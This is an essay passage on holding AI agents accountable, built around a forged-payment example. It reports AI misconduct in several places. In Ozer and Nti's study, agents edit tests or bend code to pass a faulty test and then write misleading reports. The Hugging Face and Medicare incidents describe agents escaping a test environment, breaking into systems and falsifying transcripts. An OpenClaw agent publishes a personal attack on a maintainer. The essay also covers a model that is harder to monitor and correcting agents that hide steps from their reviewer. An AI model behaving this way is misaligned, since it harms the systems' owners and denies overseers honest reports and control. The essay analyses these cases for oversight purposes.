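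A company could test most of this by planting harmless forgeries among real payments, much as Skitka planted errors in the aid. Suppose clerks with 72 seconds catch 3 forgeries in 20, while clerks with three minutes catch 17. The time limit would then explain most of the failures, and the manager should answer for them. If one clerk misses a forgery that nearly all the others catch under the same conditions, it is fair to ask her why. The company could also measure how much time is enough instead of guessing, though it would have to repeat the test whenever the agent or the methods of fraud changed.

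## Tests of whether an AI system's account of itself can be relied on

Planted forgeries would show whether a clerk had a fair chance of catching a fraud. Researchers test AI systems similarly, by planting something that affects a system's answer and checking whether its explanation mentions it. If the payment agent's explanation were false, the company could fix the wrong thing, and the next forged email would get through too.

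### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is faithful if it states what actually led to the answer. A model can write convincing reasoning that isn't faithful, because it generates the reasoning word by word, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that the words match the computation behind the answer.

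To test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They repeat the question with a hint that points to a different, wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

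Chen and colleagues at Anthropic provided a baseline in 2025 for how often models acknowledge the hints they use. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Each model's rate fell between 39.7% and 89.9%, and its size hardly predicted that rate.

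These higher figures don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 score. Young thinks the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depends on how the chains are graded. Young had a language model grade them, then compared the results with a second method that looked for key phrases first. For the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second 97.3%. No human labelled a sample to check which was more accurate. Any single percentage is therefore rough, though neither method found a model that always acknowledged the hint.

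Models acknowledged hints least often when the hint referred to an answer they had supposedly given earlier (35.5%), and most often when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%). An email from an apparently familiar supplier is more like a hint giving a professor's opinion than one from a stolen answer key, so a model may leave it out when explaining its decision.

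*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that looking for certain words can mislead if a model repeats a hint that didn't affect it. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model reconsider option C, and it finds a real argument for C. Its chain of thought then gives the argument that produced the answer and omits only what prompted it. This is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it wouldn't satisfy a forum. A manager who asks why the supplier's account changed needs to know about the email, even if the agent also checked that the new number had a valid format.

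Some switches also happen by chance, because an unsure model may change its answer after any change in wording. A company testing its own agent should therefore run each case several times. It could give the agent the same invoice with and without a note claiming that the supplier's finance director had confirmed the new account. If the agent consistently changes the record only when the note is there, its explanation should mention the note.

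### What the reasoning contains and the report leaves out

Managers and auditors usually read an agent's final report, not its chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young calls this suppression, but that seems too strong because the prompt asked the model only to select an option.

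Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested agents that had to submit a report. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They instructed the agent to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said they would accept the work when all the tests passed. An agent that followed both instructions could not pass all five tests. Ozer and Nti counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the tests or rewrote its program to satisfy the faulty test. Each model worked through 120 episodes.

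| Model | Episodes with cheating | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 |

The last two columns count only episodes with cheating. The Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes. The other models nearly always recognised the conflict in their reasoning, but in about a third of their cheating episodes they either didn't report it or implied that the program followed the specification. GPT-5.6 typically reported that all five tests had passed, which was true but would mislead anyone who didn't know how it had passed them.

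The analysis of these reports is weaker evidence than the cheating counts, which Ozer and Nti took from the code, because they designed the analysis after reading the transcripts and used two language models as judges. GPT-5.6 and Gemini also provide only summaries of their reasoning. Claude helped write the study's software, but the researchers have published the code and transcripts for others to check.

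The cheating was partly due to unclear instructions. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave the faulty test failing and report it, no model cheated in 280 further episodes. But unclear instructions don't excuse a misleading report. Kimi K3 broke the specification as often as Qwen, yet usually told the user what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected.

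Asking a model beforehand how it would behave was not much use either. GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of the programming episodes. The payment agent's promise to its manager that it will always verify a changed account would therefore be weak evidence that it will do so.

Reading the agents' reasoning would have exposed most of the cheating, but that safeguard may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The safety documentation, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, calls the change a "substantial decrease". The findings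 come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions than Sol did. A company that switched to Astra might therefore have fewer incidents to investigate but find each one harder to explain. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method that trains a model to report its own violations. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and is then prompted to write a confession, which lists every instruction the answer should have followed, says how well it followed each one, and notes anything unclear. The researchers used this procedure in a quarter of the training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.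 A separate language model scored the confession for accuracy, and a bad original answer didn't lower the score.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes an example in which the researchers asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each. In its confession, the model reported that the counts were wrong.

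The researchers ran 12 evaluations, five of which tested whether the model made things up. The combined results for those five were:

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Made nothing up | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The article doesn't account for the remaining 4.7%. On these figures, the model's confessions covered about 93% of its inventions, but about 22% of the confessions were false. A manager who acted on every confession would waste a good deal of time, though that may be worthwhile when a missed error costs €40,000.

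The Decoder reports an overall hidden-violation rate of 4.4%. If that is a share of all responses, as in the table above, the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. The average also obscures a weak result in at least one of the 12 evaluations, where the model confessed less than half the time when it misbehaved.

Confession training doesn't help when a model doesn't recognise that it has done something wrong. The payment agent mistook a forged email for a real one. Unless the company had told it to verify changed accounts, it broke no instruction, and even an honest confession would have left out the mistake. OpenAI's researchers found that most failed confessions involved unclear instructions, which is another reason for a company to write down what its agent must check.

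False confessions can also be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) examined 14 models with planted quirks and found that confession rates varied greatly with both the quirk and the question. A control model with no planted quirk still produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession, and its content depended largely on the question. An investigator who asks the payment agent why it helped a fraudster may therefore get a confession that merely repeats what the question suggested, so it is safer to ask, "Why did you change this record?"

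Deciding how to respond to a true confession is harder. Penalising a model for misconduct it admits can train it to behave well, but it can also train it to misbehave and deny it. OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid this by keeping confession training separate from training on the tasks, using different examples. Ye similarly asked that people be able to disclose AI's part in their work without automatic penalties. But accountability requires that an account can have consequences. It is probably safest to base any correction on independent evidence of what the agent did, and never to treat an agent worse for reporting truthfully than for staying silent.

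*Split Personality Training* (2026) also warns that confession training could in theory make a model's ordinary work worse, because it adjusts the same parameters the model uses for that work. The paper instead proposes training an add-on to do the honest reporting and keeping it switched off while the main model works. Training the add-on can't change how the main model behaves, for better or worse.

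### Whether a model can observe its own states

A sincere explanation can still be wrong. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people explain themselves, so it could produce a plausible account of its own reasoning without access to that reasoning.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's report of its internal state to be genuine. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would have differed if the internal state had differed. The state must affect the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written and could reread. Lastly, the model must represent the state as its own before describing it. This criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it.

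Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether models could detect changes he made to their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For example, he recorded the activations for a passage in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison passage. He added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected and correctly identified the injected concept about 20% of the time, and only when he injected it in the right part of the model and at the right strength. Even in successful trials, the model might invent other details, such as how the thought felt.

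Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a manager would ask, which is whether an act was intended. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it. The model normally described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it described the word as intended. The model's claim about its intention therefore depended on its internal state as well as the text. But the experiment shows that someone with access to the model can make it claim to have intended an act it never chose.

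Later work makes it less likely that these results are a fluke. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the injection did not change the transcript. The models' responses still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The paper does not claim that models have a dedicated capacity to monitor their own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applied Lindsey's criteria and identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where it locates the injection.

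None of this helps much with a payment made last week. If the company starts a new session and gives the agent only the log, the agent has to infer its reasons from the record, as an engineer would, so its answer may be correct but isn't introspection. Even if the session still contained the whole conversation, the agent would be relying on an ability that failed far more often than it worked in Lindsey's tests.

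### A record the agent can't rewrite

The company therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent. In the payment case, a useful log would contain the email as it arrived, the agent's instructions and model version that day, every action the agent took in the payment software and its result, what the clerk's screen showed, and when she approved the payment. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but a log designed for fixing software may not show who wrote an entry or whether entries are missing.

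The payment software, the mail server and the approval screen should each record their own events. The agent should not write this record itself, because it could leave out the same things as the reports in Ozer and Nti's study, even without intending to deceive anyone.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a stricter format for groups of AI agents, machines and people. Each message between them has five parts:

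- its author
- its content
- references to the earlier messages that the author acted on
- the change that the author intends to bring about
- a digital signature

At regular intervals, a separate recorder calculates a short code from all of that period's messages and publishes it. Altering any message later would change the code, so an insurer or regulator who kept the original code could detect the alteration.

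The references are the most useful part for accountability. When the agent changed the supplier's record, it would have had to cite the email, and its signature would commit it to that claim before anyone knew about the fraud. The agent could not then leave the email out of a later explanation unnoticed. The citation could still be incomplete or wrong, since it is also the agent's own statement.

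### Tracing the loss through the record

Audita also tries to work out who caused a bad outcome. It first discards any act whose intended effect never reached the outcome. It then grades the remaining acts using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A failure to act can also be a cause, such as the clerk's failure to make the phone call. Finally, it reruns the events without each suspected cause and reports only those whose removal makes the outcome less likely.

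To investigate the lost €40,000, an investigator could rerun the morning without the forged email and see whether the agent still changed the account. This is the planted-hint test in reverse, and it doesn't require the agent to explain anything. The agent's explanation would still help the investigator choose what to remove first. In Du and Chen's tests, each additional possible cause doubled the computing time, and the system could analyse at most about eight in one second.

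Audita finds someone culpable only if they caused a loss and broke a duty that the organisation had registered in advance. In one set of tests, AI agents worked together on school mathematics problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. In at least 95% of the failures that resulted from a single fault, both a solver and the aggregator were causes, so an investigator who named only one of them would have missed a cause.

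Du and Chen measured each method by its distance from the correct division of responsibility, so a perfect score is 0. A language model that read the log and named a culprit scored 0.589. The Shapley value scored 0.223, and Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the correct answers to the mathematics problems. But the Shapley value did better than Audita on the smallest of the three models tested.

The second set of tests used simulated factory incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita scored 0 on every type of incident. Its most useful result was that it blamed no one in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Language models acting as judges always named someone, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. A company that asks a chatbot to find the culprit in its logs should expect to get a name even if there is no culprit.

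Audita also resisted tampering. Forged messages did not change its verdict, while the same forgeries in an unsigned log put the blame on an innocent party in all 450 trials. Deleting messages made the verdict less precise, but the system flagged each deletion and its estimated range always included the correct value. In another 600 incidents, an insider with a valid signature arranged events so that an innocent party helped cause the harm. Audita correctly recorded that party as a cause but never as culpable.

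Audita's perfect scores show only that the program applies its ideas of cause and duty accurately, because Du and Chen derived the correct answers from the same ideas. The scores do not show whether those ideas are right. All the incidents were simulated, and the mathematics failures included faults that the researchers had planted.

Audita's verdict also depends on who writes the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the registered duties but not the events, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If the company registered a duty for clerks to phone suppliers but no duty for managers to give them enough time, Audita would find the clerk culpable but not the manager. The manager might not even appear in the record if he set the time limit in a conversation. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility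 but didn't wrongly blame anyone as a result.

Exact reruns also require the original model and settings. If a company rents its model over the internet and the provider has updated or withdrawn it, the company has to settle for a statistical estimate. Without any reruns, a simplified version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of 184 recorded failures, no better than language-model judges, which scored between 41% and 51%. A log that can't be rerun can still show what happened, but it's much weaker evidence of why it happened.

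### Whether correction works as a consequence

Once a forum has established what an agent did, it needs a way to change what the agent does next, and threats seem unreliable for this. The three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main study did so in 67% of episodes with a threat of shutdown and 68% without one. A scenario of repeated failure and criticism raised the figure to 86%. Criticizing an agent for a lost payment could therefore make it more likely to take shortcuts with the next one.

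Telling agents that a human auditor would review every change reduced cheating from 97% to 75% of episodes for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but had no clear effect on the other models. The study's planned test, which pooled the original five models, found no significant effect after correction for multiple testing. The sentence clarifying which instruction took priority worked best, and anyone who runs an agent can add one like it in a minute.

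Retraining changes the model itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do the retraining. They studied ten kinds of misconduct, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing. A forged email asking for a change of bank account resembles prompt injection, although it relies mainly on a false claim about who sent it.

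For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small language model for about half an hour. Three to five benchmarks measured progress, and the scoring rewarded methods that improved all of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also withheld one benchmark from the agents.

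The leading method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misconduct in almost all of the longer, open-ended audits. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. The payment agent's developer should therefore retrain it on a varied set of forgeries, rather than only the one email that fooled it, and keep others for testing.

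The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems for which the researchers proposed a method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150.

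A more serious limit is that the method works only for misconduct that someone has already learned to measure. A developer can count how often a model obeys a hidden instruction, but cannot benchmark a fault that nobody has noticed. The method also reduced misconduct without eliminating it. The researchers found cheating by the agents doing the correcting in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as building training data to imitate the benchmark or hiding a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. That reviewer also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it could miss some of the same problems as the agents it was checking.

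Retraining has one advantage over penalties for people, because a developer can replace every copy of the model with the corrected one. Restriction and withdrawal are cruder but more certain. If the company removes the agent's permission to edit bank details, the agent can't make that mistake again, whatever it has learned.

But an AI system can be corrected without being held accountable, since a measure is only a repair unless it follows from a forum's judgement of the actor's explanation. The retraining in the study was only a repair, because nobody asked the models to explain a particular act. In August 2026, OpenAI left a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, because the model might have dangerous cyber capabilities. This was a precaution rather than a sanction, since it was based on what Astra could do and not on a judgement of its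 explanation of something it had done.

After the lost payment, the company could make retraining part of holding the agent to account. It would question the agent, check its answer against a rerun, and then have the developer retrain it to correct the fault the inquiry found.

### How far today's systems get through the process

At the information stage, current systems can supply an account, but a forum shouldn't accept it without checking. Accounts leave out something important anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending on the model, the task and how researchers measure omissions. The best results, such as those of the two Claude models, come from a few small programming tasks. A forum that has a sound log and can rerun events can test the most important parts of an account.

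AI systems are less reliable at the discussion stage. They can answer questions and withdraw claims, but a leading question can produce a false confession, and their predictions of their own conduct may be wrong. A forum can use the discussion to decide what to investigate, but it should not treat a system's agreement as proof.

The evidence is strongest for correction at the last stage. Clearer instructions and retraining can change an AI system's later conduct, though people have to arrange both. Developers can measure how much the conduct changes, at least for faults they know how to test for.

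None of these experiments followed a system through all three stages. A company could do so by giving its agent a harmless forgery to process, questioning the agent, and rerunning the case to check its answer. The company could then correct the fault and send a different forgery a month later.

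## Incidents and interviews: who answered in practice

After a real incident, people, and occasionally an AI system, sometimes go through all three stages. Four incidents are well documented: an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face and into an Australian government website. The questions in each case are who had to answer, to which forum, from what record and with what consequence, and whether the system's own account played any part.

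### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund. According to Business Law Today, the company admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

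Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, quotes the tribunal: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay C$812.02.

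The tribunal barely had to consider whether a chatbot can answer for itself, though people often cite the case as proof that it can't. The tribunal's words "in effect" show that it was interpreting an argument the airline hadn't explained. Neither side offered evidence of how the chatbot worked or who had built it, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

The Air Canada case shows how little evidence a forum can need to hold a company to account. A screenshot of the chat and the airline's own web page were enough to show that the company had given two different answers. Because the wrong was the chatbot's statement itself, the tribunal didn't need the system to explain why it had produced it. Air Canada had promised to update the chatbot before the tribunal ruled, so the update was a repair, and the consequence of the ruling was the payment.

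### The driver in the Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. A camera inside the car recorded her repeatedly looking down.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, published its findings in 2019. The car's data showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her but never as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people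 to one.

The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Only Vasquez, the driver, faced criminal charges. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, suspended its road tests for months and later sold its self-driving division.

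The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in such a position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where public attention focused on the operators even though the control room's design had misled them.

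Vasquez fits this description only partly. She could have braked, and the board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It was fair to ask her why she wasn't watching. But she hadn't chosen the software, disabled the automatic brakes or decided that she should work alone on a monotonous route, where attention is known to lapse. The people who made those choices explained them to a forum that couldn't punish them, while she faced one that could. This resembles the results of the blame experiments, in which people blamed a machine less when a human had also made a mistake.

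Without the car's recorded data, the investigators might have learned only that the driver had looked away. The data explained the design failure well, but nobody at Uber faced a criminal penalty for the design.

### A company investigates its own agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing its models' ability to find security flaws. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July, so for at least four days Hugging Face had nobody to question about it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they were already revoked.

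OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

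What the systems had written mattered a great deal in this case. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway, while some refused.

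The transcripts helped explain why the agents did it, though not conclusively. OpenAI names the agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the goal of learning how the test was scored, which arose because the agents wrongly believed that a correct answer wouldn't count unless they had found it in the intended way. To prevent a recurrence, hiding the answers better would help in the first case, while the second calls for tests that agents can abandon without failing. OpenAI reports that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. It now trains models to stop and say so when a task is broken.

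The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though on a small scale, and a sound record needs to be one that agents can't alter. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

The agents wrote down their reasoning while they worked, and the investigators read it afterwards. Even an unedited transcript differs from an answer, because a forum can learn from it without the agent ever replying to the forum.

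### A forum on the company's terms

OpenAI invited the outside investigators and decided what they could examine. They spent six days on its premises. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start date. The terms excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry and its plans to fix the problem.

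OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. Disclosing these terms makes the report more credible, but investigators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

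By contrast, a federal agency ran the Uber investigation and decided what it would cover. On the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a commenter asked for the same level of access and editorial independence, by law if necessary. METR has since made a similar request. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

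The consequences were substantial, but OpenAI presents them as its own response. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and paused other training, and set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. When the most serious alerts go off, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider could check whether staff follow that rule, but METR's investigators had no mandate to do so because the plans for repair were out of scope.

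### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI found the Australian case while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. One of its agents, asked to research medical spending, had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct much of what followed.

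| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email |
| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
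| 6 October | 109 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer appears before a parliamentary committee |
| 10 November | 144 | The government announces its response |

At the hearing, Jason Kwon answered for the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he began with an apology and that chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff chose the address because they saw "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to tell.

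The committee handled the information and discussion stages fairly well. It obtained reasons, challenged them and heard what had changed. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies those affected even when it has only partial information, and that it had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. The committee's chair called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

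That admission shows how much the forum depended on the actor. Services Australia could confirm the weakness in its own website, but it knew to look only because OpenAI told it. The committee heard about the agent's conduct from Kwon, whose account was based on OpenAI's search of its own records.

The government then accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, with legislation due in parliament in 2027. The government will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Until the law changes, companies can decide whether to notify anyone, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry.

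None of this penalises OpenAI for what happened in June. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report carried by HeadTopics, says that the agent had broken no current law, that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the company wasn't expected to face consequences. If that is right, OpenAI has borne only the damage to its reputation and the cost of its new precautions. Bovens would probably still count the hearing as accountability, because public condemnation can be a consequence, but Kun, who wants a sanction, might not.

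The government also had delays to account for. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before it reached the people who coordinate national cyber security. The public knows this because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. The rapid review would be the obvious place to examine these delays, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government released only the recommendations. Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, was one of the agencies that took part in the review.

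### What practitioners say

Incidents show what happened to a few organisations. *No One to Blame* instead examines the conditions under which accountability can't be achieved, using interviews with people who work with AI. Its researchers began with 15 academic papers, then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven were legal specialists and seven worked on the social side of technology. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, and the others reviewed the results in regular meetings.

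The 20 themes that emerged fall into three groups:

- Structural conditions come from organisations and law. Many teams and suppliers share the work, nobody can sanction some of the actors, and the rules are unclear.
- Technological conditions come from the system, which may be too opaque to trace, too fast to supervise or unable to learn from punishment.
- Normative conditions come from people's attitudes and incentives, such as shifting blame, presenting AI as beyond human control or putting profit first.

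The academics and the practitioners emphasised different problems. The counts below show how many passages supported each theme, not how common each problem is.

| Theme | Passages in the papers | Passages in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see how the system decides | 54 | 16 |
| Companies describe AI as inevitable or ungovernable | 27 | 4 |
| Laws and rules are unclear | 18 | 38 |
| Staff don't know or use the relevant standards | 0 | 20 |
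| The person named as responsible has no real authority | 3 | 3 |

The fourth row contains the study's most useful finding. Writers on accountability tend to propose better standards, but some of the people who build these systems may never have read the existing ones. An auditor could check this quickly by asking engineers which standard applies to their work.

Some interviewees raised familiar puzzles on their own. One asked whether a developer still answers for a model after it has learned from new data for six months. This is the same problem as Matthias's example of a lift that changed its own settings. Another thought it inadequate to punish a machine that nobody can rehabilitate.

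### Responsible on paper

*No One to Blame* uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases in which someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. The term overlaps with "moral crumple zone", but it describes a person's powers before the harm rather than who gets the blame afterwards. A compliance officer who can't stop a product launch has nominal responsibility even if nothing goes wrong. She becomes a moral crumple zone if something goes wrong and the company blames her.

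The clerk in the payment case comes close to nominal responsibility. She can reject a payment, but 72 seconds is rarely long enough to find a reason to. Vasquez had full authority to brake but none over the test programme, so her responsibility was nominal for every decision except braking. The idea makes sense, but the study supports it with only three passages from papers and three from interviews, too few to estimate how many companies appoint people who are responsible in name only.

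Even less evidence supports "accountability washing", a phrase from a single interviewee, a researcher on responsible AI. It describes organisations that use a system's opacity as cover while presenting the system as objective and outside their control. Such tactics come up much more in the papers than in the interviews, as the second row of the table shows. Practitioners may not notice them or may take them for granted, or academics may overestimate them.

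Among the incidents, Air Canada's defence is the nearest example of washing, and it failed. OpenAI's language is harder to classify. The company wrote that its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", which could sound like an excuse, but it also said the incident should never have occurred and described the warnings it had missed. Its description of the agents' actions seems accurate, and would become washing only if the company used it to avoid answering for the incident. The Australian government, which had no interest in protecting OpenAI, also called the system "a rogue AI agent".

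### An agent with no visible owner

*No One to Blame* tried out its framework by turning its 20 themes into questions and applying them to OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

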